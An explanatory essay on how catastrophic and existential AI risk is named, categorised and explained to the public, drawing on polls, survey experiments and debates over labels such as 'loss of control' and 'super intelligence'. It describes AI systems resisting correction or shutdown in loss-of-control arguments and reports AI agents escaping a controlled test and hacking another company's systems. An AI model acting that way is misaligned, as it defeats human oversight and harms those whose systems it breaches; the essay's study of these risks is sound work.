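# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to the public: categories, labels and tiered explanations

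## What has to be explained, and how success is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and some researchers think it could cause human extinction. Scientists, companies, campaigners and reporters try to explain this risk to people who do not work on AI, such as voters, journalists, teachers and legislators. They choose a name for the danger, sort dangers into kinds or rank them on a scale, express the likelihood as a number or a word, and decide how much of the argument to give and which harms to mention first.

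Communication about catastrophic AI risk now has a large audience. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. They may not be able to explain the reasons for those calls.

### The dangers in question

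An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be a clear example. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a large country's power grid for a winter, a great many people might die, but humanity would recover. Present harms are those that AI already causes, or is widely thought to cause, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children.

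Two further terms describe how a harm comes about, whatever its size. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as a terrorist group would if it used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Something close to this happened briefly, on a small scale, in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. A catastrophic loss of control would follow the same pattern, but with far more capable systems and no way to shut them off. Politicians have started to use the distinction between misuse and loss of control. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman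 from California, named two dangers of AI on television that September, "either the loss of control or misuse", in CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026).

Researchers who expect loss of control start from how companies build these systems. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up pursuing something that only looked right during training. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, and companies are racing to make systems more capable than the people who would have to correct them. Researchers who do not expect loss of control dispute steps in this argument. Some doubt that current methods will produce machines that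 surpass people in all areas, or that trained models have stable goals at all. Others expect failures to appear early and small, while people can still fix them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describe another reason for optimism, which the physicist Greg Kestin put to Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on stage at Harvard. Large language models learn from human writing, so they may interpret human goals and values better than earlier designs would have. The usual reply is that a model could know what people want without acting on it, and much of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably make a model do both.

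### Why it is hard to explain

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this size, so speakers can't point to a past example, as a doctor warning of an epidemic can. They rely instead on analogies, thought experiments and much smaller incidents.

The lack of precedent also means that listeners have no record of past cases to check probability estimates against. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reported. Listeners can easily take the spread in these estimates as a sign that nobody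 knows anything.

The argument is also long. Soares took about 13 minutes at Harvard just to summarise it, and a conversation of about 35 minutes followed. One common form has five steps: companies will build systems more capable than people; the systems will pursue goals; training will not reliably give them the intended goals; people will fail to notice or correct this in time; and the result will be a disaster on the scale of extinction. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, for the whole argument. At 90% a step the result is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%. Readers who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different probabilities. The multiplication can also mislead, because it counts only one route to disaster and there may be several.

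Most people have seen *Terminator*. When a reporter asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film and recalled that "the robots came back and killed everybody" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The plot gives anyone explaining AI risk a familiar picture of machines that turn on people. But it also includes walking robots and a battlefield, which are unnecessary to the argument, and it may lead an audience to treat the whole subject as entertainment.

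### Understanding, belief and action

A text about AI risk can do three different things to its reader, and discussions of "what works" often run them together.

Understanding means that the reader can restate the claim correctly. Asking people whether they understand is a poor test. A survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that people's actual knowledge of AI did not match their own assessment of it. A better method is to have people judge whether statements are true or false. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) did this in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison report, for "hallucination", the term for when an AI system produces false or invented information. Only 39.7% of respondents agreed that they knew what people mean by the word, but 67.6% correctly rejected the statement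 that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, and 50.9% rejected the statement that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. Researchers could build a similar test for loss of control, with a statement such as "an AI system would have to hate people in order to harm them", which is false on the argument given above.

Belief means a change in the reader's estimate of the risk or concern about it, and the two can differ. CBS News polled Americans in September 2026 and headlined a video about the results with the claim that most Americans "think" AI will harm humans (CBS News on its video page). Its article on the same poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reports that most "worry" about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% may worry about it a good deal and still think it will not happen.

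Action means that the reader supports something or does something. Writing to a legislator takes much more effort than ticking "support" beside a proposed law, so careful researchers distinguish stated support from what people do.

Success at one does not guarantee success at another. A reader may follow every step of the argument but reject the third step and come away less worried than before, in which case the explanation worked but did not persuade. Another reader may be frightened by a vivid story about vengeful robots without understanding anything. Someone else may support strict rules for AI companies out of worry about jobs, with no view on extinction. Theusch is concerned, but he told the reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

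An explanation is accessible if readers with no background can restate its claim after reading it. It is accurate if the claim they restate is supported by the evidence and includes the uncertainty and disagreement about it. Both standards concern what readers understand, so an explanation can meet them without persuading anyone. A page on which every sentence is true is still inaccurate by this standard if most readers leave it thinking that scientists are certain of extinction.

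### How a survey experiment works

Researchers find out what a text does by running a survey experiment. They recruit, say, 2,000 people, and a computer assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. One group reads the explanation. The other, the control group, reads nothing or, better, a text of equal length on another subject, so that both groups spend the same time and effort. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because chance alone decided who read what, the groups should resemble each other in age, politics and prior opinion, and the researchers can put a difference in the answers down to the text, within the limits of luck. Those limits are calculable. Suppose that 52% of the readers and 45% of the control group call loss of control a serious risk. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference of 7 points is

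1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The control group matters because opinion can change without any intervention. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both. Opposition to new data centres in the respondents' own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. If a campaigner had sent these people a leaflet in May and compared their answers before and after, the leaflet would have appeared to raise opposition by nearly 12 points. Individual answers can also change when the overall result barely does. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change within the margin of error, but the correlation between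 people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Researchers who preregister a study publish which outcomes they will compare, and how, before they collect any answers. A team that measures twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "effect" for a text that does nothing. Without a published plan, the team can report that result and leave out the rest.

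Samples come in two main types. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. A probability sample starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses, and gives everyone on it a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center (2026) provided tablets and data plans to panel members without internet at home for the surveys it ran entirely online between 2016 and 2024. Pollsters who rely on opt-in panels correct them by weighting, which counts under-represented people more heavily. CBS News/YouGov (2026), for example, weighted a May sample of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race and education. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology. The weakness of probability samples is that most people decline to take part. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026)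 reports a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 29.7%, which multiply to a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. The sample type matters somewhat less for an experiment than for a poll, because random assignment makes the groups comparable in any sample. But the size of the effect in that sample may differ from its size in the whole country.

Finally, timing matters. Answers given a minute after reading reflect what is fresh in people's minds, and perhaps what they guess the researcher hopes to hear. A delayed follow-up, which asks the same people again weeks later, shows whether a change lasted. Follow-ups cost money and some participants drop out, though the Annenberg pollsters kept 93% of theirs over four months.

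### A before-and-after survey

The Harvard study by Kestin and Soares had no control group. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and answer Kestin's questions. Of these, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean, based on the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 did not change. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved up and none moved down, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority,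 in the wording of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, rose from 93% to 96%.

The event probably did change some minds. News is unlikely to have shifted many answers within an hour, and it makes sense that people new to the arguments moved most. It is harder to say how much of the shift the arguments caused. The participants had just listened to a speaker with a firm view before answering the same questions again, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have pushed answers upward. Soares was the speaker, author of the book and co-author of the study. The audience was also not typical, since its median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%. Polling a random half of the room only before the talk and the other half only after would have removed the effect of answering twice, though not the social pressure. A second survey a month later would have shown whether any change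 lasted.

The survey also didn't test understanding. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but it may equally reflect the feeling of clarity that an hour with a fluent speaker tends to produce.

### Where the public stood in 2026

Eom and colleagues published their report in June 2026, using answers collected between 7 and 16 October 2025 from 2,519 US adults on a commercial web panel. They mainly asked how risky respondents thought artificial intelligence would be for society, for the average American and for "you personally". One of the two strongest answers was chosen by 48.6% for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves, so respondents saw AI as more of a danger to others than to themselves. The 48.6% needs some care because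 the report's summary calls those two answers "very or extremely risky", while its table of results has "mostly risky" and "very risky". Only 19.9% chose the strongest option for society.

Respondents had first read a description of AI whose examples included self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces and music recommendations. A person who then answers "very risky" might be thinking of car crashes, surveillance or a machine takeover. The 69.5% who at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences might also have had any of these in mind.

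The September poll for CBS News came closer to measuring concern about loss of control. It found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that respondents generally wanted to slow development without stopping it. They were hopeful about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. Harm to "people" could mean harm to only a few, so the finding is more about AI autonomy than the scale of harm. An earlier poll from March 2025 asked whether AI "will create more problems than it solves"; 44% thought so, 25% expected the reverse and 31% did not know (CBS News, 2025).

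Survey questions about people's general mood towards AI get rather different results from questions about extreme risk. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, little changed from 50% a year before. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

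Americans' views of AI risk may be starting to divide by party. In the autumn of 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no party gap on risk to society: 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans gave one of the two strongest answers. A year later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The questions and samples differ, so the two surveys cannot establish a trend by themselves. The October 2026 AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times also found a party gap, with about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans saying that AI is developing too fast. Most people in both parties, however, want the government to keep AI under human control.

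## Names for the danger

People usually hear the name of a danger before any explanation of it, and the name shapes what they expect. It affects which disasters they count as examples, and it carries associations from films, politics or ordinary speech. Listeners also infer from it who is to blame. "Rogue AI" suggests that the machine is at fault, while "defective AI" would suggest that the manufacturer is.

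The common labels for AI danger refer to different kinds of things. "Existential risk", "extinction" and "catastrophic risk" describe outcomes, while "loss of control" and "rogue AI" describe a way those outcomes could come about. "Superintelligence" is a technology, and "AI safety" is a field of work. Swapping one label for another usually changes the claim as well as the wording, which makes the labels hard to compare in an experiment.

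### Names for the outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present meaning in a 2002 paper. Philosophers and research institutes like the term because it covers more than extinction, including outcomes such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The adjective can confuse newcomers, because in everyday English "existential" describes a mood, a school of philosophy, or a threat to the survival of something such as a country or a firm. In a company's share prospectus, an existential risk would normally mean bankruptcy. Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its own prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the words "to humanity" were needed to rule out that reading.

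"Extinction" needs no explanation. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk used it, and campaigners who want to be blunt prefer it. It is narrower than "existential risk", since it excludes a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors, and it does not describe how AI could cause the disaster. It is also easy to ridicule. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* recounts that President Trump, in his speech to the United Nations in September 2026, dismissed claims that AI could "kill us all" along with claims that robots could attack people.

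Specialists separate extinction from other catastrophes because extinction rules out recovery, but most lay people give that difference less weight. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Participants thought extinction should be prevented, but most did not see the step from 80% to 100% as a larger loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. More did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. So a speaker who says "existential" to stress permanence probably has to explain the permanence too.

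Many legislators and AI companies prefer the term "catastrophic risk", which sounds sober and does not commit them to a view about extinction. But the term has no fixed threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treated ten million deaths as clearly enough for a global catastrophe. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Bill Gates warned in 2026 that AI could drive events that cause "a billion deaths", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. That would be a catastrophe by either standard, but most of humanity would survive. Lay listeners also know "catastrophic" from engine failures and knee injuries, so they may well accept the phrase without picturing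 anything on that scale.

### Names for the way it happens

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "loss of control", in the specialists' sense of AI that people cannot stop or correct, among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Politicians such as Ro Khanna have taken it up too. The phrase sounds like a driver's skid. It suggests an accident, and it places some responsibility on whoever was supposed to be in control. (Some writers go further and propose "accident risk".)

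The phrase "loss of control" is weak because it leaves unclear who loses control, and of what. One political canvasser, writing online, reported that voters were surprisingly open to the idea that "we could lose control over it". Another participant in the discussion doubted that the voters meant what the canvasser meant. This person argued that most resentment of AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, none of which the voters control, so that is what "loss of control" calls to mind. A third said that ordinary people do ask whether AI will take over the world, though they take the threat to jobs more seriously. These are impressions, and nobody in the discussion had asked voters what they understood. But the ambiguity matters, because someone who fears corporate power may want regulators to break up the big AI firms, which would do little for someone who fears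 a system that no firm can switch off. A poll question about "losing control of AI" would not distinguish between these two fears.

The longer phrase "AI systems that nobody is able to shut down" avoids the problem. It's clumsier, but it names what escapes control, so readers are unlikely to take it the other way.

Journalists often use "rogue AI", and so do some researchers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio titled a 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He used the term for an autonomous system that behaves in ways catastrophically harmful to people, whatever the cause. In ordinary speech, a rogue is a scoundrel or an employee who knowingly breaks the rules, and films reinforce the suggestion of bad intent. The word can therefore lead readers to think, wrongly, that an AI system would need malice to do harm. News writers also apply it to much smaller events. Tom's Hardware describes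 the security incidents of 2026 as AI "going rogue", so a reader may see the phrase in a report about a hacked company before seeing it in an argument about human survival.

Some experimental evidence from the art market suggests that such language shifts blame. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an image-generating system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. Those given the agent description saw the system as more humanlike and divided responsibility differently between it and the people behind it. "Rogue AI" may similarly draw attention away from the company that built and released the system, but this is a guess based on a very different case.

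### "AI safety"

The term "AI safety" describes the remedy without specifying the danger, so people interpret it differently. Many researchers use it for technical work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, often with catastrophe in mind. A parent may think of protecting children from chatbots, and an engineer may think of testing a self-driving car. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Ministers said at the time of the renaming that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which suggests that some people had thought it would.

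The breadth of the term "AI safety" helps in building coalitions, because hardly anyone is against safety, but it makes opinion harder to measure. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79% of Americans put AI safety ahead of having the most advanced models. As with the general poll questions about AI risk, the respondents may have had quite different dangers in mind.

### "Superintelligence" and "super intelligence"

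The standard definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. A program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. Both critics and builders use the word. Campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence, and Meta named a research division after it. Critics use it for the point past which people could no longer expect to outthink or correct the machine.

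In September 2026 the US government adopted nearly the same term for AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order that followed cites no other consultation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The order, which Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It also commits the executive branch to not acknowledging the old terms where the rule applies. Laws keep their wording, and agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

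Section 3 of the order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes software that recommends films, which is much less capable than any person. Specialists, however, reserve the name for machines far more capable than everyone.

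The name may not stay tied to that definition. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that only Congress can change the legal definition and that a broader or narrower one could alter which products existing laws cover. Even on the day of signing, officials used the name both for all AI and for only the most capable systems. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, and its voluntary controls and audits are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

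"Super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same in speech. According to MeriTalk's transcription, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" would secure a prosperous future. In the official sense, a ministry adopts it by installing translation software, but in Bostrom's sense, Kratsios was recommending machines that nobody is sure how to control.

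The two meanings conflict most directly in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and after the November 2026 elections Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a permanent ban. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bills would also pause more advanced systems, using a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Numbers and statutory definitions can keep a law clear whatever agencies call the technology, but a voter who hears only the headline doesn't see them. If "super intelligence" is the government's name for AI, a ban on superintelligence sounds to that voter like a ban on chatbots and translation tools.

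The official name may calm people or alarm them. The White House wants to convey what the technology can do, and its fact sheet criticizes "artificial intelligence" for implying mere imitation or automation of human thinking (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). The government also used the new name for America.gov, a website where people can ask about federal services in plain language. A citizen who learns the word there may find it absurd that superintelligence could end humanity. But Jean-Pierre Dubé, who teaches marketing at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP that if "artificial" frightens people, "super" sounds more worrying still. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell, added that the new name implies surpassing human intelligence rather than imitating it (HotNews.ro's *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență"*).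 A CNN/SSRS poll that September gives Dubé some support, though it did not test the name. It found that 88% of Americans were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans (The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*).

The closest evidence on the effect of the name itself comes from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses, which now asks about "Super Intelligence" and notes that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9% between one round and the next. The share answering "no" fell by 3.9 points, while the share answering "yes" fell by only 0.4 points. We would expect this pattern if firms without AI became unsure what the question meant. It doesn't prove that the new name caused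 the change, because no group of firms kept the old wording, and an outside analysis of the survey found that the source files do not show when the wording changed.

Few people have adopted the name so far. In the month to late November, "artificial intelligence" drew more Google searches than "super intelligence" in all 50 states, The Daily Beast reported. About one in twelve online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the name, according to a Washington Post count cited by IBTimes UK. The blurring may therefore stay mostly within government documents, though legislators and their staff read those documents.

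### Experiments on names for the technology

Researchers have tested names for the technology more thoroughly than names for the danger. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test for their 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They asked 2,000 US adults which of ten applications, including Google Search and driverless cars, used a technology. Each respondent saw one of four randomly assigned terms for that technology, which were "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics".

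The name made a statistically significant difference for nine of the ten applications (*Appendix C* of the report). Zhang and Dafoe ran ten tests, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by ten and accepted only results that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time. The gap between terms was clearest for industrial robots, followed by Google Search. Only "social robots that can interact with humans" drew similar answers under all four names. After adjustment for how long people took on the survey, those who saw "automation" ticked about one more application than those who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" ticked about half an application fewer. "Machine learning" and "AI" produced about the same number. People polled about automation therefore have partly different machines in mind from people polled about AI, even when the questions are otherwise identical.

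A second test in the same survey had a different result. Each respondent read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Average agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point between the groups, which chance could easily explain. But the statement was bland, and 82% of Americans agreed with it, so there was little room for any name to raise support.

The "super intelligence" order gives ordinary AI and far more capable machines the same name, but Americans were already distinguishing between them in 2018. For another comparison in the report, Zhang and Dafoe asked the same people that year whether they supported developing AI and whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", described as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Support for the second was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale,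 with a margin of error of 0.04. This was not a test of a label, because everyone answered both questions and the second came with a description.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) compared "AI" with plainer terms in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*. In the first study, 397 people rated the properties of systems under ten different names. In the second, 622 people read descriptions that used these names for systems making particular kinds of decisions. The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The systems were ordinary decision-making tools, so the results can't show whether a warning about catastrophe would be more or less convincing if it used "algorithms" instead of "AI".

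The closest evidence on names for the danger itself comes from experts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. A narrower version of the question named human inability to control future AI systems as the cause, and the median answer from 661 researchers was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause such a disaster, so the narrower question should have produced the lower estimate. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The finding cannot settle which label suits the public, because the respondents were specialists and the question added the phrase about control to the word "extinction" instead of replacing it.

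No widely cited experiment has tested how the public responds to the same description of AI catastrophe under different names. We therefore don't know how the choice between "existential risk", "global catastrophic risk", "extinction", "loss of control" and "rogue AI" affects public understanding. Claims about what lay people take these phrases to mean are mostly inferred from ordinary usage. A proper test would need a large sample, because five labels make ten pairs to compare. With 1,000 people per group and the same correction for multiple comparisons that Zhang and Dafoe used, responses to two labels would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Differences that large are uncommon when only a word or two changes.

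### What the climate labels showed

Climate researchers have tested whether a problem's name changes how serious people think it is, but this work is missing for AI risk. In the early 2000s Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, advised his party to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". Villar and Krosnick (2011) tested this in *Global Warming vs. Climate Change, Taxes vs. Prices*, with an experiment inside a national US survey. Americans as a whole rated the problem equally serious under either name, but Republicans rated it more serious when it was called "climate change", and Democrats when it was called "global warming".

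*"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) found that the name used in a survey question had a large effect on belief. Among Republicans, 60.2% agreed that "climate change" was happening, but only 44.0% agreed that "global warming" was. Democrats stayed at about 87%, so the gap between the parties was 26 points with "climate change" and 43 with "global warming". Part of the effect may come from other wording in the question. The "climate change" version referred to the world's temperature "changing" and the "global warming" version to it "going up", and a person can consistently accept that temperatures change while denying that they are rising.

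Stronger names for climate change have worked no better than familiar ones. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" raised no more concern than the familiar terms, and "climate justice", which fewer people knew, raised less. The choice of term made little or no difference to support for climate policies. *Climate Change Terminology Does Not Influence Willingness to Take Climate Action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of ten terms on 6,132 people in 63 countries, which found no effect on willingness to act.

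Some of this very probably applies to AI too. An average can hide groups that react in opposite ways, so a test of AI labels should report results by party. Dramatic names are not reliably more persuasive than familiar ones, which is a reason to doubt the value of coining new terms for AI risk. A label can also change the beliefs people report in polls without changing their willingness to act.

The small effects on action are harder to apply to AI. By the time of the recent experiments, people had been hearing about the climate for decades and most had made up their minds, so a new name could change little. Views of AI catastrophe are newer and may be easier to change. "Global warming" and "climate change" also refer to much the same process, whereas "extinction" and "loss of control" are different events, so people's answers could differ because they were asked about different things. The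 partisan associations of the AI labels are not yet settled either, though Trump may be settling one of them. Arnold & Porter noted that in October 2026 he declared that the White House would regard anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

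## Sorting the risks into categories

Anyone who explains more than one AI danger has to group them. A speaker who goes from deepfakes to engineered viruses to lost jobs to machines that resist shutdown, without grouping them, will probably leave the audience uneasy but unable to say why. Headings such as "misuse" and "accidents" help. These are categories, which sort risks by kind but don't show which is worst, because ranking requires levels.

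### What categories are for

Grouping makes a list easier to remember. In a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Gordon Bower and colleagues, people recalled two to three times as many words from lists organised under headings as from lists in random order. The list of AI dangers is too long to learn unsorted. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database built mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contained 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications by spring 2025.

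Headings also show what an explanation has left out. Slattery and colleagues sorted their collection of risks into 24 kinds and checked how many each source document mentioned. The average was eight, a third of the total, and the most thorough document mentioned 19.

The third use of categories is to work out who should act. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a Center for AI Safety paper for a general audience, suggests remedies for each of its categories. It recommends better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers to counter people who would use AI as a weapon. It recommends audits and stronger information security to counter careless developers. A reader who accepts a category is already partway to accepting its remedies, which is one reason people argue about categories so much.

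A scheme can sort risks by different principles, just as an investigator might sort house fires by cause (arson or faulty wiring), kind of harm (burns, smoke inhalation or lost property), timing (during construction or after people moved in) or speed (a gas explosion or a smouldering sofa). Each principle works on its own, but a list that mixed them, such as "arson, smoke inhalation and explosions", would count some fires three times and miss others. Several well-known schemes for AI risk mix their principles in this way, which explains most of the overlaps below.

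### Misuse and accident

The simplest scheme sorts risks by cause into two categories, misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described it as the prevailing approach in the field. Their misuse category covers unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones such as faked videos meant to disrupt politics. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone.

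Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the categories of misuse and accident useful but too narrow, because they direct attention to the last step before the harm. Policymakers who look only at that step will try to deter the culprit or train the engineer better, but the trouble often starts much earlier. Some historians think that Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War, even though the trains worked and nobody misused them, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise everything or nothing. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

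They called this a structural perspective, since it concerns people's incentives and surroundings. Their best illustration is a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but others under the same pressure might well have made the same choice.

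Risk categories can also overlap when people and AI systems both get what they want. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, sorts disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI system wanted it and its makers did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. Grace doubts that these definitions help much with realistic cases. She imagines AI systems that give a businessman a thriving company and gain control of the future in return, leaving everyone else worse off. This outcome requires both a selfish human and an AI system with the wrong goals, so it counts as both misuse and misalignment. Grace considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, rather than an exception.

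### Whether to call it an accident

*Proposal*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, recommends the term "accident risk" for the possibility that an AI system kills a great many people without its makers wanting it to. The post supports this with two invented conversations. In the first, Bob tells Alice that he worries about existential risk from AI, and she keeps assuming that he means misuse. He tries the old fear that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and then the technical term "instrumental convergence", but neither helps. In the second, he says "accident risk". Alice immediately thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents, and Bob only has to add that the damage would spread far beyond the laboratory. The post puts the chance that Alice reads further at about 10% after the first conversation and 30% after the second, but these figures are also invented.

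The post mentions two more advantages of comparing AI to dangerous factory machinery. The comparison leads people to expect proper risk management, since society doesn't let a factory run such machinery just because the owner means well or one expert has a brilliant safety plan. It also discourages people from attributing human motives such as hatred to AI, because nobody attributes them to a machine like a hydraulic press.

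Commenters on the post saw problems with the comparison. One said that "accident" implies that things are safe unless something goes wrong, whereas some safety researchers expect disaster unless developers take great care. Another thought the situation would be more like a war, because the system would be acting against people. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up but do not resist cleanup.

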